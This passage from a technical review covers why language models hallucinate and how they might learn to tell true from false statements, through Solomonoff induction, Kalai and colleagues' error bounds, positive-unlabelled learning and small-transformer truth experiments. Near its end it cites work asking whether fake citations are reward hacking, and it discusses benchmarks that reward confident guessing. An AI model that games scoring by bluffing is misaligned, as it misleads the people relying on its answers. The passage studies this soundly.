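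The sum includes each program $y$ that produces $x$, but not longer versions of that program with extra bits at the end. A text of a million alternating 1s and 0s has a high probability for its length, because a very short program can produce it. To find the probability that the next symbol is 0, the learner divides $\lambda(x0)$ by $\lambda(x)$. Every program that reproduces the text so far contributes to the prediction, and shorter programs count for more.

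Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions become accurate. Let $\mu$ be the process that really generates the text, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Let $s_n$ be the expected squared difference between the learner's probability and the true probability that symbol $n$ is 0. Then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}s_n\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu).$$

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the text. If it takes a million bits to describe the process, the total squared error is at most about 347,000. On average, the learner can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 35 million predictions, a tiny fraction of a text with trillions of symbols.

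The proof depends on the fact that the random bits might happen to start with the shortest program for $\mu$. The chance of this is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the computer would then generate text exactly as $\mu$ does. So for every text $x$,

$$\lambda(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x).$$

Poor predictions lower $\lambda(x)$ relative to $\mu(x)$, and this inequality limits the learner's total loss from them to $K(\mu)$ bits. A standard inequality then converts this limit into Solomonoff's limit on squared error.

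Chater and Vitányi used the same limit to show that the learner eventually stops overgeneralizing. They assume that the text contains only grammatical sentences. Let $\Delta_j$ be the expected probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical words at position $j$. Their proof gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\Delta_j\le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

although the theorem as printed has a larger constant. If the learner gives 10% of its probability to words that can't come next, it has only 90% left for those that can, which wastes at least 0.15 bits on average. For a process that takes a million bits to describe, it can do this at most about 6.6 million times on average.

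A similar theorem limits the opposite mistake, giving a possible word far too little probability. The learner never gives such a word zero probability, because for any text that $\mu$ can generate, some program generates it too. On average, a text drawn from $\mu$ will contain at most $K(\mu)/5.2$ words whose probability the learner underestimated by a factor of 100 or more.

The ideal learner can succeed where Gold's learner fails partly because it has an easier task. It only has to predict what people say, so it can disagree with them forever about sentences nobody uses. Chater and Vitányi give the example of "goed" as the past tense of "go". Most verbs have only one past tense, so the more often a learner hears "went", the more confident it can be that "goed" is wrong. In Gold's game, "goed" could be correct but appear only after a billion uses of "went". That could fool the ideal learner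 too, but it would cause only a few bad predictions.

*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) explains how a learner that favors simplicity can learn an exception to a rule. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A grammar that includes this restriction takes more bits to write down but encodes the text in fewer bits, because it reserves no codes for contractions that nobody uses. If the restriction adds 50 bits to the grammar and saves a tenth of a bit each time it applies, the savings equal the added length after 500 uses.

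Some exceptions apply so rarely that learning them takes a very long time. In 2010, Hsu and Chater estimated how much exposure to English an ideal statistical learner would need to learn various restrictions. Their estimates ranged from a few months to more than a lifetime.

### Why a computer can't run the ideal learner

Calculating $\lambda(x)$ requires knowing which programs produce $x$. Some programs run for a very long time before writing anything, and no general method can determine whether a program that has stopped writing but is still running will ever write more. A computer can estimate $\lambda(x)$ by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate will rise towards the true value, but the computer can't calculate how close it is.

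No program can calculate the ideal learner's predictions. If one could, another program could use those predictions to write a text $x$, always choosing a next symbol that the learner gives a probability below 60%. Such a symbol always exists, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 can't both be above 50%. After $n$ symbols, $\lambda(x)$ would be below $0.6^n$. But the program that writes this text has some fixed length $K$, so $\lambda(x)$ can never fall below $2^{-K}$. This is a contradiction once $n$ is large enough that $0.6^n$ is less than $2^{-K}$.

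Any real learner therefore has to use short descriptions it can find, which may not be the shortest. Chater and Vitányi leave open how much this matters. It might make learning only slightly less accurate, or it might prevent the learner from extracting most of the information in the text.

Bienvenu, Monin and Shen proved in 2014 that no algorithm can exactly identify every computable distribution from independent draws. Their proof refuted a claim in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2011), which had announced such an algorithm.

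Vitányi and Chater corrected the theorem by restricting the candidates. In the simplest case, some program must be able to list them all. No such list can contain every computable distribution, but it can contain many, including all the grammars of a standard probabilistic type whose probabilities are fractions. Their learner also compares observed frequencies with the candidates' probabilities.

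They could prove less about text in which each part depends on what came before, as in ordinary writing. Their learner then settles on a process that could typically have produced the text, but several processes may fit this description and make different predictions. For example, an endless run of a's is typical of a process that only writes a's. It is also typical of one that flips a coin at the start to decide whether to write a's forever or switch to b's after the first thousand. After a thousand a's, the probability that the next letter is also an a is 100% under the first process and 50% under the second.

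### From grammar to truth

All of these learners try to recover the process that generates the text. For grammar, this is close to the real goal, because what counts as English depends on how English speakers talk, and "goed" would be English if enough people said it. It is further from the goal of recognizing falsehood, because Sydney wouldn't become the capital of Australia no matter how many people wrote that it was.

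The theorem on overgeneralization carries over to truth if the text contains no falsehoods. The proof requires only that the excluded words never occur, so it also holds with "false" in place of "ungrammatical". The ideal learner would then give less and less probability to false continuations, without seeing any negative examples.

This proof no longer works if the text contains unlabelled falsehoods. If 10% of documents unpredictably name Sydney as Australia's capital, the ideal learner, like a pretrained model, will approach a probability of 10% for "Sydney". By the standard of Solomonoff's theorem, that prediction is perfect, and more text of the same kind won't change it.

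Hsu and colleagues (2011) left open whether their learner could find the correct structure behind text with errors. *A Probabilistic Identification Result* (McCreath, 2000) presents a learning strategy that handles noisy examples as long as they are independent. But a learner can discount errors only if something distinguishes them from correct examples, such as being rarer, and popular myths may be more common than their corrections.

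Knowing what sentences mean wouldn't solve the problem either. Hsu and colleagues (2013) show that the ideal learner can connect sentences with meanings if it receives examples that pair them. But a false sentence also has a meaning, so the learner would still need to know whether the world matches it.

Absence is also weaker evidence about truth than about grammar. A grammatical rule applies to many sentences, while a fact may appear in only one or none. Suppose people write a particular dog's correct birthday once in every trillion statements. A random sample of ten billion statements would omit it 99% of the time, and would probably omit any particular wrong date as well. Kapur and Bilardi's learner could eventually distinguish the correct date from the wrong ones, but only because it is given a minimum frequency for each truth and can keep drawing examples forever.

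How much the learner can infer from a statement's frequency depends on how often people would write it in each case. Suppose a text would contain $T$ mentions of the statement on average if it were true and $F$ if it were false, and that the mentions are independent. If the text actually contains $k$ mentions, the odds that the statement is true are multiplied by about

$$\left(\frac{T}{F}\right)^{k}e^{F-T}.$$

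Here are three cases with made-up numbers.

| Type of statement | Expected mentions if true | Expected mentions if false | Actual mentions | Effect on the odds that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar subject with few mistakes | 10 | 1 | 1 | Fall by a factor of about 800 |
| An obscure detail | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0 | Almost no change |
| A popular belief | 10 | 10 | 10 | No change |

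Low probability therefore indicates falsehood only if we also assume that people write the statement noticeably more often when it is true than when it is false, and that there is enough text for the difference to show. The learner also has to know roughly how often to expect the statement in each case. For questions with a single correct answer, it would be enough to assume that the correct answer is the most common one.

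The text alone may not show whether these assumptions hold. Vitányi and Chater point out that no learner can use observations to choose between models that give the same probabilities to every possible observation. For example, a model in which Canberra is the capital of Australia and 10% of writers wrongly say Sydney predicts the same answers, in the same proportions, as a model in which Sydney is the capital and 90% wrongly say Canberra.

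A simplicity prior could favour the first model if the rest of the text fits it better. Reports of parliamentary sittings, embassy addresses and school textbooks all point to Canberra, so a model in which Sydney is the capital would need extra bits to explain why so many writers made matching mistakes. The prior helps only if the errors are harder to describe than the truth. A myth that many writers copied from one another, and that fits their other false beliefs, may take no more bits to describe than a fact.

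## Statistical theory of telling valid statements from errors

A real model learns from a finite amount of text, in which many facts appear once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues studied how often such a model has to produce errors, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their main theorem connects generating valid statements with classifying statements as valid or erroneous. If a base model's probabilities don't separate the two classes, the theorem gives a minimum rate at which the model will generate errors.

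### From probabilities to a classifier

The theory divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements $V$ and errors $E$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the source of the training text produces statement $x$, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model generates it. The theory assumes that the source never produces an error, so the training data contain no falsehoods.

The model becomes a classifier if we accept $x$ as valid when $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. In the classifier's task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", half of the test statements come from the source of the training text and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The threshold $1/|E|$ is the probability of getting any particular error in such a draw.

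The theorem says that

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
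- $\delta$ is $|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of statements the classifier accepts. It compares how often the model generates these statements with how often the source produces them.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

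The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Let $B$ be the set of rejected statements. Everything the source produces is valid, so these mistakes make up a fraction $p(B)/2$ of the test. The model generates statements from $B$ with probability at least $p(B)-\delta$. At most $|V|$ statements in $B$ are valid, each with probability at most $1/|E|$, so valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability and errors account for the rest. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

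Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every accepted statement by a number $s$ near 1, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At $s=1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If this isn't zero, some small adjustment lowers the loss, so training hasn't finished. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments should end up with $\delta$ near zero.

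This is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has $\delta=0$. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala (2024) acknowledge in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates.

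### An unknown birthday

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person who never appears in the training text, and the only possible answers are 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the classifier's threshold is 1/364. A calibrated model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the wrong dates, but it also rejects the correct one, which makes up half of the test. So $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and

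$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\times 0.5-\frac{1}{364}-0\ \approx\ 99.73\%.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

Now suppose the model answers "10 September" for everyone. It puts all its probability on a date that is right for about one person in 365, so $\delta$ is almost 1 and the theorem's minimum error rate drops to about zero. Yet the model is wrong just as often as before. So a poorly calibrated model can still make errors, even when the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

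### Facts that appear only once

Applying this to a whole corpus requires knowing how many facts it leaves out. Nobody can count those directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a way to estimate them, which he credited to Alan Turing. If we remove one statement at random from a sample, the chance that no copy of it remains is the share of statements that appear exactly once. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so this share also estimates the chance that it will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements will concern people who aren't in the sample.

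Kalai and Vempala first applied this idea to hallucination. They considered arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, which no rule can predict from other facts. A calibrated model generates new statements about as often as its source would. If the training text gives no clue which new statements are true, and far more of them are false than true, nearly all the new statements the model generates will be false. Its hallucination rate is therefore at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus its miscalibration. They found no such statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, like 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from rules.

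The later theory adds prompts and the answer "I don't know", which always counts as valid. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ the singleton rate, the share of examples that give the only answer in the corpus to their question. If $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

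For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches the minimum. It memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly when it hasn't seen the answer. With a billion examples, its error rate is just under 20%.

The theory fits the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in the training text. But it doesn't explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles. Authors advertise their publications, so most titles should also appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may have too little capacity to store them all.

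### Why labels can't supply a missing fact

The key step in the proof of the singleton bound shows what negative examples can't do. The training text contains no information about a missing birthday, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. By then, the set of dates the classifier accepts is fixed. If it accepts most dates, it will accept most of the wrong ones, and if it rejects most, it will probably reject the right one. Its average error rate on that person's half-and-half test is exactly 50%, whichever dates it accepts.

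If a developer added ten million wrong birthdays for other people, each marked false, the model would be no better at guessing this person's birthday. Marking wrong dates for this person would help only slightly. After 100 such labels, 265 dates remain, and a guess is right 0.4% of the time. It would take 364 labels to give as much information as one true statement.

Negative examples are therefore not enough for recognizing falsehoods of this kind. They are plentiful, since a random birthday claim is almost always false, but the learner has no pattern connecting one person's birthday to another's. This is why Kalai and colleagues consider some errors inevitable even with labels.

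Even when a pattern exists, the model has to be able to represent it. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and more labels wouldn't help.

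Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher for models trained on real text, since models also copy its mistakes, but they don't analyse this case mathematically.

### Why a model can escape by abstaining

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and Kalai and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the theorem. In a variation on the birthday example, the source gives a date 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. The model gives "I don't know" probability 1, while the source gives it probability 0.1, so $\delta$ is 0.9. This cancels the 0.9 from $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and the theorem no longer requires any errors.

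A calibrated model in the same situation would say "I don't know" 10% of the time and guess a date the other 90%, almost always wrongly. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would therefore not solve the problem, because they reflect how often the writers didn't know something, while the model needs to abstain when it lacks the information itself. Developers have to teach this another way, usually in post-training.

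Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is avoidable in principle. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be poor at predicting text, the task that pretraining rewards.

### Scoring wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from abstaining. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

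They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if the answer is 80% likely to be right |
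|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The first version of the paper misprints the middle penalty as 2, which would make it worth guessing at any confidence above 67%.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone favors o4-mini, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that always abstained would score 0, which is higher than both.

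Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the incentive to reduce hallucination. They used four leading models of late 2025 and a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question stated no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. For example, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. When they stated the rule in the question and scored by it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for errors. When the penalty was zero, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

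Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question included the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering. So giving a model the penalty for an error doesn't ensure that it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

In post-training, a penalty for a wrong answer is a kind of negative example. Penalizing a wrong birthday doesn't give the model the right one, but penalties across many questions could teach it which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Labels can help with this because the model's errors follow a pattern, even when the facts themselves don't.

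### Tests of the theory and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that each listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often records repeated, which varied the share that appeared once from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. An increase this gradual is consistent with the theory because the models also became less calibrated.

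One experiment made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. When T5-Small, a small language model, was trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false output by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving with ordinary training. The timing mattered, and late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. These results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but in small, old models. They also don't show that T5-Small got better at recognizing falsehoods, because repetition mainly makes a model return to facts it has learned well.

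Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that truths are rare among plausible statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most $K$ truths and $|U|$ unseen statements, any particular unseen statement is true with probability at most $K/|U|$, so a model that can produce even one of them can hallucinate with probability at least $1-K/|U|$. Whether a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few, each of those statements is probably false.

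Das and Srivastava also point out that this framework defines truth only relative to the source. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a statement counts as true if Wikipedia could contain it. Their own experiment, which used customer reviews, has a similar limitation because the judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true.

For recognizing falsehood, the theory's most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, since this rules out telling the true ones from the false ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the assumption also leaves almost no room for scientific discovery. They revise the theory to include a set of promising unseen statements, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being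 true. Among its guesses from this set, a model should then make between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ discoveries for each falsehood. If the probabilities range from 10% to 50%, it should make between one discovery per nine falsehoods and one per falsehood.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. So the same gaps in the data can lead models to produce both truths and falsehoods, and the balance depends on how much can be inferred about the unknown facts from the known ones.

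Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Penalties alone can't prevent this loss, because they change when the model answers without improving how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

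*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that better calibration doesn't correct errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. A model that has absorbed a popular myth may answer confidently instead of abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't separate the two empirically. The later experiment with stated penalties doesn't separate them either, because it varied the instructions and scoring but not the training.

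The theorem also has limited implications for recognizing falsehood, because its classifier uses only the probability of generating a statement. A model could have better information in its internal activations and still generate errors at the predicted rate. The theorem rules this out only when the training data contain no information about the answer.

### Learning from truths that someone has marked

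Developers often have some statements they know to be true, such as entries in a reference work, and a much larger body of unchecked text that contains both truths and falsehoods. The learner never sees a statement labelled false. Researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data.

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto gave a simple solution in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether someone has marked a statement as true, which is easy to check, and then convert its output into a probability that the statement is true. This works if every true statement has the same chance $c$ of being marked, whatever it is about, and nobody marks a false one. For a statement with features $x$,

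$$P(\text{marked}\mid x)=c\times P(\text{true}\mid x),$$

so the learner divides the chance of being marked by $c$. Suppose people have marked a random quarter of all truths, and the classifier gives a statement a 0.2 chance of being marked. The statement is then true with probability $0.2/0.25=0.8$. The other 20% covers the possibility that it is false.

Ranking statements from most to least likely to be true doesn't require knowing $c$, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. To turn the scores into probabilities, Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's output over marked statements held out of training. This estimate is accurate if the features clearly separate truths from falsehoods, but otherwise several values of $c$ can fit the same data. For example, if the highest chance any statement has of being marked is 0.2, $c$ could be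 0.2, with the statements at that level certainly true, or 0.4, with those statements true only half the time.

A learner can therefore do without labelled falsehoods if the marking is random. It still needs features related to truth, so it can do no better than the other methods on arbitrary facts such as a person's birthday.

But random marking is unrealistic. If the marked statements come from an encyclopedia, they cover subjects that its editors consider important, and the classifier partly learns to recognize those subjects instead of true statements. Suppose editors have marked 25% of all truths, including 90% of those about capital cities and 0.1% of those about pets. A true statement about a dog's birthday then has at most a 0.1% chance of being marked, and dividing by 0.25 gives it at most a 0.4% chance of being true. A statement about a capital with a 60% chance of being marked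 gets an impossible 240% chance of being true.

Learning can also go wrong if the unchecked text differs in subject or style from the marked statements. In *Learning with Positive and Imperfect Unlabeled Data* (2025), Jane Lee, Anay Mehrotra and Manolis Zampetakis show that even a slight difference of this kind can cause a standard method from 1998 to fail. That method treats unlabelled examples as negatives, some of them mislabelled. They give an efficient algorithm that still works under certain limits on the difference.

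If the marking rate for each subject were known, the learner could divide by that rate instead. The statement about a capital would then have a probability of $0.6/0.9$, or about 67%. But these rates can't be worked out from the marks alone. A subject may have few marked statements because few of its statements are true or because few editors have looked at them. A developer could find out which by checking a random sample of statements on the subject, but this would produce labelled falsehoods as well as labelled truths.

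## Training experiments on text where true and false statements cluster

People still have to label statements as true before a model can learn from those labels. Unlabelled text may be a substitute if mistakes tend to occur together, because a model that detects one can then better predict the rest of the document. Researchers have tested this idea by training small models on text while controlling which statements are false and where they occur.

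### Truthful and untruthful writers

No source is right about everything, so a model needs some way to connect sources that are right about different subjects, such as a health agency on vaccines and an atlas on rivers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that mostly accurate sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from a passage whether its source belongs to the group, and continue the passage accordingly.

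Their first evidence came from Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. They built a probe that read Alpaca's activations on a TruthfulQA question before it answered and predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing. Since there was no answer yet to check, the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

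They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the gain didn't come only from practice at answering questions. But "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, and a model can learn to say "no" without any notion of truth. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Alpaca had also already been post-trained, so neither result shows what pretraining alone can teach.

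Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) from scratch on invented arithmetic so that they could control the training text. Each line named an agent and gave an equation. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20% of the time. In another corpus, agents differed in which operators they were truthful about, so no group was truthful about all of them.

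The researchers tested whether the model could predict agents' answers for an operator it had never seen them use. Both training corpora contained true answers for every operator, but only one contained a group of truthful agents. With that corpus, the model predicted true answers for an agent who had been truthful about the other operators, and false answers for one who had been untruthful. With the other corpus, it predicted false answers even for the most truthful of these agents, because the most similar agent in the training text was wrong about that operator.

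This result shows that a model can learn to tell two groups of speakers apart, which is easier than learning which group is right. The true meanings counted as true only because the researchers had picked them. Every line also named its agent, while a reader of ordinary text has to infer what kind of writer produced it. Joshi and colleagues mention that a model could use the labels on fact-checking sites to sort unlabelled statements.

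Researchers have since applied the persona idea well beyond truthfulness. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant.

### The value of one hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to separate true from false text with no help from style or a writer's name. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis says that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They built the simplest corpus with this property. Each training example is a sequence of four tokens,

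$$x\quad y\quad x'\quad y'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. For example, $x$ could stand for "the capital of France" and $y$ for "Paris", followed by "Churchill's nationality" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in the sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the full list of attributes. Nothing marks which kind of sequence it is.

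A single hidden bit, $T$, therefore determines whether the whole sequence is true. A model that has memorized the facts can usually infer $T$ from the first statement and use it to predict the second attribute, $y'$. If the first statement is true, $y'$ will be correct too; otherwise, it could be anything.

Suppose $\rho=0.99$. A model that ignores the first statement has to hedge by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99. This costs it 0.0145 bits in each true sequence. It also has only 1% of its probability to spread over all the attributes in case the sequence is false, which costs it an extra 6.64 bits in each false sequence. Knowing $T$ avoids both costs, so the average saving is $0.99\times0.0145+0.01\times6.64\approx0.081$ bits. In general, when the list of attributes is long, the saving approaches

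$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

| Truth rate $\rho$ | False sequences | Saving per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1 | None | 0 |

The saving depends on clustering. If each statement were true or false independently of its neighbour, the first would give no information about whether the second was true, and the saving would be zero at every $\rho$.

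### Comparing the stored fact with the stated one

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer simple enough to analyze, to see how a model might compute $T$. In a transformer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. They fixed the attention to always average all the tokens so far, gave each token its own coordinates in the activations, and trained only the matrix $W$ that determines what each token contributes to the average.

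After training, the contributions had a simple structure:

$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y.$$

Here $e_x$ is the coordinate that marks $x$ as an input, $u_y$ is the coordinate that makes the model predict $y$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ correctly belongs to. The numbers $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\beta_1,\beta_2$ are positive.

"The capital of France" therefore raises the prediction "Paris" and subtracts from its own input mark. "Paris" lowers that prediction and adds to the mark for "the capital of France", so their contributions largely cancel when the two appear together. If "Tokyo" follows "the capital of France" instead, nothing cancels, because "Tokyo" changes the coordinates for Tokyo and Japan. The squared length of the resulting vector is therefore greater for the false pair than for the true one by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$.

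A linear probe can't detect this difference directly, because it gives each coordinate a fixed weight and adds up the results. The true pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo contain the same subjects and attributes as the false pairs France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris. Each activation is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute, so the two true activations add up to the same total as the two false ones. Any linear score therefore has the same total over both sets, and can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

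Normalization lets a probe separate true pairs from false ones. Like most transformers, the model divides each activation vector by its length, which shrinks long vectors more than short ones. Suppose all four numbers in the formulas are 1. After a true pair, the vector contains only the current token's mark and a mark for its position, each of size 1, so its length is $\sqrt2$. After a false pair, it also contains four leftovers of size 1/2, so its length is $\sqrt3$. Dividing by the length makes the position mark about 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones. A probe can then separate them by checking whether this coordinate is above 0.64.

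The model can use the same effect when it predicts the second attribute. After a true first statement, the vector is shorter, so normalization magnifies the stored answer for the second subject and the model becomes more confident. After a false first statement, the stored answer for the first subject also remains and the two answers are equally strong, so the model's prediction is flatter. This is appropriate because the second attribute is then random.

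### Memorization first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained every part of a one-layer model, including its attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho=0.99$. During training, they fitted probes to the activations to see whether true and false sequences were linearly separable. The model never received the labels used to fit the probes.

The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first statement, so it was not using the first statement's falsehood to predict the second.

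The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen almost a million sequences, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false first statement. A probe can sometimes find information that a model doesn't use, so this change in behaviour is important evidence that the model used the encoding. As in the simplified model, the probes did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it.

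By the end of training, a probe at the second subject ranked a true sequence above a false one 91% of the time. The result held for larger sets of facts, up to 4,096 subjects, though scores were generally slightly lower. It did not hold when the model's activation vectors had only 32 numbers instead of 256, perhaps because that left too little room for both the facts and the comparison.

### One false sequence in a thousand, or none

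The researchers then varied the proportion of false sequences. The encoding took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared at $\rho=0.999$. These runs lasted about 20,000 batches, so only about 2,600 of the 2.6 million training sequences were false. At $\rho=1$, when every sequence was true, the encoding never appeared.

The table of loss reductions suggests why. When there are no false sequences, checking the first statement doesn't reduce the loss. The first statement also adds noise to the prediction of the second attribute, so the model learns to attend only to the second subject. The activations there then contain no information about whether the first statement was true. Ravfogel and colleagues derived this shift in attention mathematically for true sequences, but acknowledge that the derivation doesn't explain why the encoding still emerges when a few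 sequences are false.

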